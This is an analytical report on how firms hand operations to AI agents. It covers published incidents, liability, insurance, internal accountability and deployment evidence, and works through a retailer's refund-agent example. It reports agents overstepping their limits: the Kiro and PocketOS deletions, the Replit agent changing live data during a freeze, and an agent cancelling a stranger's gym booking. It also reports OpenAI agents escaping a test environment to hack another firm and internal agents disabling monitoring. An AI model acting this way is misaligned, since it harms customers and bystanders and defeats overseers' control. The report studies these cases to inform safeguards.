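Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about what caused an outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI programming agent, change a system that customers used. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it. Amazon normally requires a second person to approve such a change, but did not for this one. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that this outage and another involving an AI tool were "small but entirely foreseeable".

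Amazon attributes the December event to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It says the event affected one service in one region and that no customer asked about it. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, shows customers what they are spending. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". It had told the newspaper that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so the dispute may partly be about what counts as an AWS event.

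Their accounts of the December incident agree on more than the dispute suggests. Both say that permissions were too broad, and Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a coincidence. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but the comparison with ordinary tools is less convincing because an agent chooses its own steps. A permission that went unused for years can therefore become dangerous once a firm gives an agent access to it.

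Amazon responded with several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. This would help under either explanation. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

The second dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website, which had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. For six hours, one of them kept customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts two news reports based on internal documents. The Financial Times reported that a document for a meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that someone removed the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had written that safeguards for generative AI were not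 yet fully established. Treadwell also planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI and that its systems let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. It updated its internal guidance but denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. However, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* says the company added reviews by senior engineers.

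According to Amazon, a person was using the tool as an assistant, but having that person between the tool and the system did not prevent the outage. One of the retailer's clerks could likewise miss an error if they ask an assistant how long customers have to report damage and it gives last year's deadline. The old page would also mislead a clerk who read it directly, but a page usually shows its date, and a one-sentence answer may not.

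### A stranger's place on a waiting list

In August 2026 Australia's cyber agency published a notice, based on an ABC News report, about a personal AI agent that had interfered with a gym's bookings (ASD, 2026). According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, a man asked his agent, which ran on Claude through the open-source program OpenClaw, to book him into a popular class. The agent found that it could reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. The man was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him to the top. It replied that it had already cancelled the place of the person in first position while testing what it could do.

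The man told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The stranger would have had to rejoin at the back of the waiting list, and nobody appears to have told them. The gym's software checked a user's identity before making a reservation or adding someone to a waiting list, but not before cancelling. The man then had the agent draft a report of the flaw to the software supplier and approved it for sending.

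Florian Roth, a security researcher, argues that the user had asked for something that no legitimate feature allowed. But according to the ABC, the cancellation came before that request. The limited evidence for the episode rests largely on the user's account and messages. The software company declined to discuss the episode, and the user has reportedly deleted his blog post about it. The agency's notice repeats the ABC's story without independently confirming it.

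The case is relevant to the retailer even though no firm was running this agent. Customers will send their own agents to its order system, and those agents may try any operation the system accepts. The retailer should check who is asking before a cancellation as carefully as before a payment.

### Sorting the failures by level

Pan and colleagues' four levels help separate failures of the technology from failures around it. If an agent skips a check and then exceeds its authority, the same action can be a failure of both the operational loop and conduct. Pan and colleagues place the Air Canada chatbot, discussed below, at the first level. This report applies their definitions to the published accounts to classify the other entries in the table.

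| Incident | Technical component | Operational loop | Conduct | Network or governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Wrong answer about rollback | Did not stop after empty query results | Changed live data during a freeze | Development agent could reach the live database |
| AWS Cost Explorer | None reported | Chose to delete a live environment, by the newspaper's account | Unclear, because the role permitted it | Overly broad role, no second approval |
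| Amazon's shop | Advice based on an outdated wiki | None reported | None reported | Old guidance still in use, one team's error could spread |
| PocketOS | None reported | Did not verify what the volume held | Used a token meant for another job | Unlimited token, backups stored with live data |
| Gym booking | No identity check on cancellations | Tested a cancellation on a real booking | Removed another customer | Nobody reviewed actions that affected other people |
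| Air Canada | Wrong information about fares | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The governance column has an entry for every case except Air Canada. Companies reported separating databases, restricting access, delaying deletions or rewriting guidance, and none of the reported repairs involved a better model. This supports the view that a firm can prevent a lot of damage without waiting for more reliable agents.

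Hindsight accounts for some of the pattern, however, because an investigator can find a control that would have prevented almost any accident. Companies that sell AI tools may also prefer to blame a permission setting, which they can fix quickly, rather than the model. And a better model might have avoided several of these incidents despite the bad permissions, in which case the weak safeguards would have gone unreported.

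### Why incident lists can't give failure rates

Six incidents are very weak evidence of how often agents fail, and 600 would be little better without a record of how many deployments they came from. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. If those cases came from 10,000 deployments, about 1.9% of deployments had a reported case, compared with 0.02% if they came from a million. Cyera sells security products for AI, so it has a commercial interest in a high count.

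A rising count doesn't necessarily mean agents are getting worse, either. If reports triple in a year while firms use agents ten times as much, reported failures per use have fallen by 70%.

The number of AI incidents also depends on what counts as one. Amazon's bad week in March contained several if the deleted line in the internal document was right, one if we count only the case that involved an AI tool, and none if Amazon is right that the cause was unrelated to AI. The same problem affects Amazon's claim, reported by The Decoder, that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools. To test that claim, Amazon would need to compare failures per change for similar changes made with and without AI.

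Public lists also depend on what companies disclose. By The Stack's count, AWS publishes a full account of only about one incident a year. Retellings can also present disputed claims as fact. The AI Incident Database's *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026) reproduces a blog post that treats the second AWS outage as established, although Amazon denies it. Someone who counted articles could also count one outage several times.

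Surveys have the same weakness. Asking firms whether an agent caused a serious error in the past year can make a safer agent look worse if it takes more actions. The refund agent takes 7.3 million actions a year, so even if it meets its target of one serious error per million, the retailer has a 99.9% chance of answering yes. A firm whose agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 actions, but took only 100 actions all year, has a 90% chance of answering no.

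Even so, a retailer that reads about PocketOS can check that afternoon whether its backups sit on the same volume as its live data.

### What the firm owes its customers, and what its supplier owes the firm

When an agent harms a customer, the firm that deployed it will usually face the first claim. The best-known precedent is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot gave a passenger inaccurate information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages, even though another page of the airline's website stated the correct rule.

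The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information, whereas an agent can also carry out the transaction. But the tribunal's reasoning applies easily to agents. If the refund agent writes to a customer that a $60 refund is on its way, the retailer will struggle to argue that the agent had no right to promise it.

The retailer can try to recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent, but software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. Suppose the retailer pays the supplier $10,000 a month, and a faulty update makes the agent pay $500 in every case for a day. The agent pays out $1 million that day instead of the usual $120,000. With a cap of 12 months' fees, the retailer can recover at most $120,000 of the extra $880,000, and only if it can show that the supplier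 was at fault. It would have to ask customers to return the rest of the money.

Replit's refund to Lemkin shows the same limit on a small scale, since a tool's price can be far below the value of the data it deletes. Some suppliers leave the whole loss with the customer. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear any losses caused by its AI agent.

People with no contract are in the weakest position. After the gym incident, a lawyer told the ABC that the person who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system could each be liable. Liability depends on what the user authorised and what anyone could reasonably have foreseen. Nobody is likely to pay a lawyer to settle that over one lost place in a gym class.

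### What insurers will cover

A firm that can't pass a loss to its supplier may hope to pass it to an insurer. General liability policies cover injury and property damage to others, and errors-and-omissions policies cover professional mistakes. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are now spreading through both, and that most clients haven't checked their cover. Three months earlier, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing for this.

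Many other policies don't mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market is split, with no clear standard, and that this silence could lead to disputed claims. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, but agents don't fit the definition neatly. A policy that pays only for intrusions by outsiders might not cover the PocketOS incident, where the agent used a valid token while working for the company that lost the data.

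Insurers have reason to be cautious because the risk is hard to price as well as new. In the earlier example, the refund agent's data leaks cost an average of $730,000 a year. A retailer whose agent leaks data a tenth as often should pay far less for cover. But an insurer that knows only about published incidents can't tell the two apart, so it may overcharge the safer one or refuse both.

Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco startup that raised $10 million in October and wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Monitoring could give Harbor the exposure data that other insurers lack. It would also give Harbor some control over what its clients' agents may do, so clients would need to know who pays if its software blocks a day's worth of legitimate refunds.

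### Product liability in the EU

EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains that EU consumers have been able to claim compensation for defective products since 1985 and that the rules changed in 2024. The new directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after the deadline. ActuIA points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable even if it was not at fault, so an injured person has to prove that the agent was defective but not that anyone was careless.

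The directive covers injury and some damage to private property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or data that people use for their work, so it would do little about most of the incidents above. The deleted databases held business data, the gym member lost only a place in a queue, and a refund to the wrong card is a purely financial loss. The directive matters much more to a firm that sells an agent for controlling heating systems or medical devices.

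National law decides the remaining cases. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over a fault, but later withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that develop, adapt and deploy a system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament want to revive the idea, but that the centrist parties disagreed about it in October 2026. A retailer that sells in several EU countries may therefore face different rules in each.

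### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. In the suit, the state calls the company a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

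OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports since July and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the suit's allegations.

Bonta also said that the attack was one of 80 known incidents, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). This is another count without a measure of exposure, but exposure may matter less here because the state is arguing that OpenAI knew about the danger, not that its agents fail at a particular rate. Firms therefore have reason to take their own incident records seriously. If a retailer logs 80 wrong refunds and changes nothing, those logs could be used as evidence that it knew about the problem.

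The suit targets a developer over its own tests, so a ruling would not directly settle what a retailer owes when it deploys an agent. But Bonta rejected blaming machines and said that the people who "create and operate" them must accept responsibility, a description that includes a retailer operating an agent.

### Who answers inside the firm

None of these laws specifies which of a firm's employees should answer for an agent. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its authority as tightly as an untrusted service account's. They also warn against treating the agent as accountable, so someone else has to be accountable for what it does.

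The EU's code of practice for the largest AI models divides responsibility for risk into four parts, which DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses. The code applies to companies that provide these models, not firms that use them, but the same division would suit a retailer. The second column applies it to the refund agent.

| Responsibility | Refund agent |
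|---|---|
| Risk oversight | A board committee sets how much risk is acceptable and questions the managers |
| Risk ownership | The head of customer service decides what the agent may do and answers for the results |
| Support and monitoring | Risk staff track error rates and advise the owner |
| Assurance | Internal auditors test whether the controls work and report to the board |

The code also requires providers to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement is easy to neglect. If the head of customer service is formally responsible for the refund agent but the IT department edits its prompt and controls its payment tool, the head of customer service will be held responsible for the IT department's decisions.

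The Kiro case shows why a firm should name the owner in advance. Amazon's explanation was "user error", but the user could be the engineer who ran Kiro, whoever set up the role, or whoever decided that a change made through Kiro needed no second approval. Without a named owner, the blame tends to fall on the last person to touch the system, who often had the least power to make it safer.

A firm needs a log from which it can reconstruct the agent's decision to settle such questions. In the kettle case, the retailer would want to know whether the agent opened both orders, what instructions it had about duplicates, which version of the prompt it was running and why the action gate let the payment through. If the agent saw both orders and had no instruction about duplicates, the owner has to fix the policy. If the order tool returned only one of them, the retailer may have a claim against the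 supplier. The agent's own account can't establish which of these happened, just as the account given by Replit's agent couldn't establish why it deleted a database.

The agent must not be able to change the log or switch off the alerts. According to Boone, Bonta noted that OpenAI had reported in October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The retailer could have the payment tool and the order database write their own records somewhere the agent has no credentials to access.

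Someone on duty also needs the authority to stop the agent without asking first. If a fault makes the agent pay $500 in every case, and the night supervisor needs 40 minutes to reach a manager who can approve a shutdown, the delay alone costs about $28,000 unless a spending cap stops the payments sooner. Even with the authority, a supervisor who expects to be blamed for 2,000 late refunds will hesitate, so the owner should say beforehand that a mistaken shutdown is acceptable.

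A person with a stop button would have made no difference at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds. When an action is that fast and hard to reverse, the firm has to build a delay into the system, as Railway did for deletions. If the retailer holds every refund for 24 hours, the supervisor has a day to stop it, but the customer with the cracked kettle waits an extra day for $60.

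## Where have firms handed operations to AI, and with what results?

Incident reports leave out the deployments that went well. The most detailed study of agents in everyday service is *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) (not the Pan who wrote about reliability engineering). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use, some with hundreds of users and some with more than a million a day.

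Most of these agents had little freedom. About 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. About 74% of respondents had people evaluate their agents' output, and 92.5% said their agents served people rather than other software.

These percentages are imprecise, partly because respondents could skip questions. The 68% is based on 60 answers and the 74% on only 31. Even with a random sample, the margins of error would be about 12 and 15 percentage points. The evaluation question also allowed several answers, so the 74% includes teams that combined human checks with automated ones.

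An agent can also serve people without being under their control. Of the agents' main users, 52% were employees and 40% were outside customers. The refund agent would count as serving people, but a customer who asks for $60 does not review the payment. A ten-step limit would not stop the payment either, because the agent settles a whole case in ten actions.

### How unreliable agents reach production

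The teams in the study named reliability as their main development problem, but they had still put their agents into service. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues say this was possible because the agents were restricted. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of the main tasks in advance. For example, an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It has freedom only within each task.

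Other teams restricted what the agent could do. One agent investigates faults in live software and writes bug reports, but can't change anything. Another can explore freely, but only in a sandbox, and its changes must pass automated tests before they reach the live system. Several firms released agents to their own staff first, because mistakes do less harm there and an expert is close by.

Two thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for a result, which leaves time for checks. The refund agent has time for them too, because a customer who has waited three days for a kettle will hardly notice a two-minute delay before the payment.

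The study can't show that these restrictions made the agents succeed, because it sampled only systems that had already reached a pilot or production. Teams whose agents failed may have used fixed workflows and human review just as often. The unfiltered survey allows a partial comparison because it includes research prototypes, which ran many more steps than deployed agents. The researchers think teams restricted their agents before release, but the prototypes with the most freedom may never have been released.

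Among respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent, but this is weak evidence because people who preferred the alternative would mostly not have deployed an agent. Only 39% compared their agent with existing software or human work, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test tasks with known answers.

The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks, the Americas, and companies that allow their staff to give interviews. The researchers warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The best models available to these teams were OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both well behind today's. Some products have loosened their controls since then; Claude Code, for instance, now approves most of its own actions by default.

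### Writing and releasing software

Agents have gone furthest in software, partly because tests catch many errors before release. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents were among the tools developers used most for writing and testing code, but developers still relied on manual checks to decide what reached production.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Both can be true because writing a change and deciding what it should do are separate jobs. The remaining 12% is harder to interpret. If those changes are mostly corrected typos and routine updates, a bank can learn very little from them about letting an agent change its payment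 system.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research and development had not accelerated significantly from end to end, and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Within weeks the company was describing a larger role for its agents. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that they now control part of the lab's computing budget, and choose and run experiments for the next Gemini model. Google hasn't disclosed how much of the budget they control. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the Gemini models, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

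The work may have changed between October and November, or the two statements may be based on different measures. Either way, the computing budget is a case of autonomous use in which mistakes do fairly little harm. A badly chosen experiment wastes computer time, which the lab can cap in advance, and no customer loses money.

### Diagnosing outages

Agents can help engineers find the cause of an outage by reading logs quickly, without having to change the live service. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages, but 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output.

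That second figure matters even though engineers make the repair themselves. Suppose they need 60 minutes to find a cause unaided. When the agent's answer is right, they need five minutes to check it. When it is wrong, they lose another 20 minutes following it and then start from scratch, for a total of 85 minutes. If the agent is right 70% of the time, the average falls to 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 85 = 29 minutes. If it is right 20% of the time, the average rises to 69 minutes. The agent saves time only if it is right more than about 31% of the time, and a firm that doesn't measure quality can't tell whether it is.

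Two of the teams that Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed had incident agents, and neither let the agent carry out repairs on the live system. One agent recommends actions that engineers execute, and the other writes bug reports. So the evidence here is mostly about adoption, and doesn't show how much sooner services recover or how often an agent allowed to make repairs would make things worse.

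### Did firms lose trust in agents over the summer?

VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveys companies about agents roughly every month. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that the share fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. "Trusting" here means that a firm already let certain changes go live on automated test results alone, or was building systems to permit this within a year.

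In August, only 32% of firms with autonomous agents already allowed such changes, and they limited this to specific low-risk agents or changes. These firms were about 38 of the survey's 140 respondents. Another 24% were working towards allowing them. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%, an increase VentureBeat calls statistically significant.

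That test accounts for chance in who answered, but not for differences in the kind of people who chose to answer each month. The July and August respondents were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI (53%, compared with 44% in July), though Plumb points out that support also fell among those with the final say, from 88% to 61%.

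In the same survey, the share using OpenAI's own evaluation tools also rose from 31% to 59% that month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the two groups of respondents probably differed in ways the survey didn't record. Some of the fall in trust may be real, but one month's change between two such groups can't establish that.

The August survey also found that 61% of respondents whose firms test agents before release had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. Because one failure is enough for a yes, respondents at firms that release more will answer yes more often. The result still shows that passing the tests doesn't rule out such failures, which is a plausible reason for keeping a person in the release process.

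Upgrading an agent is slow too. In VentureBeat's October survey of companies with at least 100 employees, 47% of respondents said their firm had replaced the model in a live AI system in the past year while keeping the rest of the application. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 70% of these swaps took at least a few weeks of extra engineering and 36% took more than a month. Only 13% took almost no effort.

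One team in the earlier interviews kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break an agent that depended on the old model's behavior. A better model therefore doesn't immediately improve a deployed agent. If the retailer needed six weeks for each swap and changed models twice a year, it would be requalifying the refund agent for nearly a quarter of the year.

### Banks, utilities and customer service

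*Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) reviewed deployments outside the technology industry in November 2026. Most of the published results come from the companies or their suppliers, and Lorica advises some scepticism about the numbers.

At Duke Energy, an American utility, agents coordinate engineering simulations for planning the electricity grid, and engineers review the results and make the decisions. At DBS, a Singaporean bank, chains of 70 to 80 specialised agents help prepare credit memos, which the bank uses to decide on loans, and people remain responsible for the final analysis. Both count as assistive use, however many agents are involved. The Duke account comes from Amazon's press site and the DBS account from Google's cloud blog, and Amazon and Google both sell the technology described.

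The final analysis matters in the DBS chain because errors can accumulate across agents. If each of 75 agents did its part correctly 99% of the time, and nothing corrected their errors, only 47% of memos would be free of error. Later agents presumably correct some mistakes, but the number of agents and the speed of the work don't show how many errors the bankers find or miss.

Lyft, the ride-hailing company, is closer to the retailer's situation. Its AI agents deal with customers directly, and it sends sensitive matters such as fraud and safety to people. It doesn't script every step the agents take. Staff who know customer support write the prompts for simple issues. Engineers supply the tools and automated checks and review each prompt before it goes live. Data scientists run the evaluations.

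In February 2025 Lyft and its supplier Anthropic announced that AI had cut the average time to resolve a customer's request by 87%. The companies' figure measures speed and doesn't show whether requests were resolved correctly, since an agent could also save time by approving every refund immediately.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, about two thirds of its customer service chats, including some about refunds. It said customers were as satisfied as with human staff and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive said too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company partly changed course by hiring people for customer service again.

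The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. The assistant may have answered common questions well and the rest poorly, which an average would hide. A count of repeat enquiries would also leave out any customers whom the assistant overpaid or who gave up.

Other results in Lorica's review measure speed or uptake, not how often the agents are wrong. Trane Technologies, which makes heating and cooling equipment, reports that an agent cut a 20-minute diagnosis to about 20 seconds in an internal benchmark. That would shorten a two-hour visit that includes the diagnosis by about 16%. AGCO, a maker of farm machinery, has several hundred agents in production.

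### Driverless taxis

Records are longer and better for AI that operates in the physical world. Driverless taxis are the strongest case because the firms count their miles, American rules require them to report crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and the taxis can be compared with human drivers on the same streets.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest American driverless taxi service. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers its crashes with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused suspected serious injuries or deaths. Waymo's figures up to September 2025, which cover 127 million miles, show about 90% fewer crashes in the serious category.

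The researchers compared Waymo with human drivers in the areas where it operates, rather than with the national average. They used police crash data, left out motorways, and weighted the human data towards the parts of each city where the taxis drive most. They also raised the human rate for minor crashes because people don't report all of them, while Waymo has to report nearly all of its own. This adjustment favours Waymo, but it matters much less for serious injuries, which are nearly always reported.

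Insurance claims are a useful check on research by Waymo's own staff. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024), a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, counted liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26. With only two injury claims, the true reduction in such claims could be anywhere from 72% to 99%, but even the lower figure is large. Waymo staff also took part in this study, although the human claims data came from Swiss Re.

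In the insurance study, Waymo had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern safety equipment. This partly answers critics who often object that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars with worse brakes. The study did not compare Waymo with only sober, attentive drivers, who would be a harder standard.

Deaths are still too rare to compare Waymo's fatality rate reliably with that of human drivers. At the average American rate, human drivers would be expected to have only one or two deaths in 127 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive more than twice that distance without a death to show that its rate was no higher. The results also apply only to mapped streets in selected cities, mostly with mild weather. Crash rates also omit other failures. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin,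 Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December.

Waymo spent years testing with a person at the wheel before it removed the driver, and it opened its service one area at a time. When its software is uncertain how to proceed, a car can request guidance from remote staff or pull over. An AI agent that handles refunds can also stop and request guidance, and pausing a refund is safer than stopping a car in traffic.

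### Cooling systems, a chemical plant and a car factory

Google's data centres went from assistive to autonomous use in a way that firms could copy. In 2016 an AI system from DeepMind began recommending settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators found this laborious. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes what replaced it:

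1. Every five minutes, the system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use.
3. The system picks the settings that use the least energy within a set of safety limits, and discards those about which its predictions are too uncertain.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.
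5. If anything goes wrong, ordinary rule-based control takes over, and operators can switch to it at any time.

DeepMind reported average energy savings of about 30%, up from 12% when the system started. It had kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) describes a later trial in two commercial buildings, which found smaller savings of 9% and 13% against the buildings' existing controls. Results from one site, especially one run by the developer, may not hold at another.

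In early 2022 an AI system from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control equipment, ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because conventional automatic control didn't work on the column. The companies tested the AI on a simulator first and kept the plant's existing safety functions. They reported that it kept the products within specification and used 40% less steam than manual control. The plant's owner adopted the system permanently after about a year.

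By the rule of three, 35 days without a failure support only the claim that the system fails at most once every 12 days, approximately. A full year without a failure extends that interval to about four months. Neither rate is close to meeting the lowest safety integrity level, but the AI didn't have to be that reliable, because the plant's separate safety functions still protected the column.

Robots in car factories are a much newer case. Google DeepMind released a new robotics model in November 2026 (Dotson, 2026, *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*). According to the company's announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

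The announcement calls this a proof of concept, and the result is better evidence that the robot can do the task than that it can do it reliably. At a 96% success rate, a robot that packs 1,000 parts in a shift leaves 40 for someone to fix. The precision of the 96% figure also depends on the number of attempts. If it came from 24 successes in 25, the true rate could be between 80% and 99.9%, whereas 960 in 1,000 would put it between about 95% and 97%.

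### Comparing the cases

The physical systems with the longest records mostly don't use language models. The controllers for the cooling equipment and the distillation column learned from sensor readings and choose numerical settings. Waymo's driving software learned mainly from sensor data and driving, although the company has described using a component based on Gemini to interpret unusual scenes. The Mercedes robot is the exception because its models are built on Gemini. Good results from the older systems are therefore weak evidence of how often a language model will misread a customer's message, but they are better evidence of how to arrange a handover.

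| Case | Task | Fallback | Exposure published | Compared with | Outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's code | Changes to software | People steer or contribute to 88% of changes | A share, not a count | None given | None reported |
| DBS credit memos | Preparing a document | People do the final analysis | None given | None given | None reported |
| Lyft customer service | Customers' requests | People take fraud and safety cases | None given | Earlier resolution times | None reported |
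| Waymo taxis | Driving in selected areas | Car pulls over or asks remote staff | Miles | Human drivers in the same areas | Regulators, an insurer, journal reviewers |
| Google's cooling | Equipment settings | Rule-based control, operators | Months in use | Energy use without the AI | None reported |
| Distillation column | Valves on one column | Existing safety functions, operators | Days in use | Manual control | None beyond the two companies |
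| Mercedes robots | Picking and packing parts | None given | None given | None given | None reported |

Waymo is the only case with an answer in every column, and the only one where the law requires some of the answers. Firms don't always volunteer this information. California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the regulator said Cruise had withheld video of the incident. A refund agent has no equivalent regulator, so the retailer will have to compile the record itself.

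The handovers that worked best gave the AI a narrow job, with limits enforced by something other than the AI. They also usually started with a period in which the AI advised or a person stood by. Their results are also easy to observe. A crash leaves a damaged car and an energy meter gives a reading every few minutes, but a refund to the wrong card looks like any other refund. The retailer can copy the limits and the gradual start cheaply, but it would have to spend more on sampling and checking cases to get feedback close to what the cooling system gets from its sensors.

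Good records also seem to help. Lorica found that many successful deployments relied on years of earlier work on data and software. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built an assistant on a catalogue of its internal systems that it had long maintained. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records before launching its support agent. A retailer whose records clearly distinguish a customer's own purchases from gifts on the same account has removed one cause of the kettle mistake before it deploys an agent.

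### What selective reporting could hide

All of these patterns come from cases that someone chose to publish. Wood Mackenzie, an energy research company, gave an unusual look at the rest when it found that 88% of its own AI proofs of concept had never reached widespread deployment. Some probably failed because of cost or lack of interest rather than reliability. But a reader who saw only the other 12% would have a very different impression of the company's results.

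Selective publication can even make agents look better than clerks when they are not. Suppose 100 retailers each try a refund agent for a day of 2,000 cases, and every agent has the same 1% error rate as the clerks. Each retailer expects 20 errors, but by luck just under half will count fewer. If only those retailers publish, every public report will show the agent making fewer errors than the clerks, nearly a fifth fewer on average.

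Longer trials reduce this effect, which is one reason to trust Waymo's millions of miles more than a month of customer chats. But the firm still chooses which measure to report and when to stop counting. A retailer would have drawn quite different conclusions about Klarna's assistant from its first month than from the chief executive's remarks 15 months later.

Firms can also underreport their successes. A bank whose agents work well may say nothing because it doesn't want competitors to copy them, while a deleted database makes the news. A failure rate therefore can't be calculated from published successes and incidents.

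## How can a firm decide when to hand over a task?

The retailer can't learn from published cases how often its own refund agent will fail, so it has to decide from its own figures. The simplest calculation compares the cost of a review with the money it saves. Let p be the chance that the agent gets a case wrong, L the loss from a wrong case, c the cost of reviewing one case, and d the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

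If the agent acts alone, the expected loss per case is p × L. If a clerk reviews the case first, the retailer pays c, and the errors that the clerk misses still cost p × (1 − d) × L on average. Skipping the review is cheaper when p × L is less than c + p × (1 − d) × L, which simplifies to

p × d × L < c.

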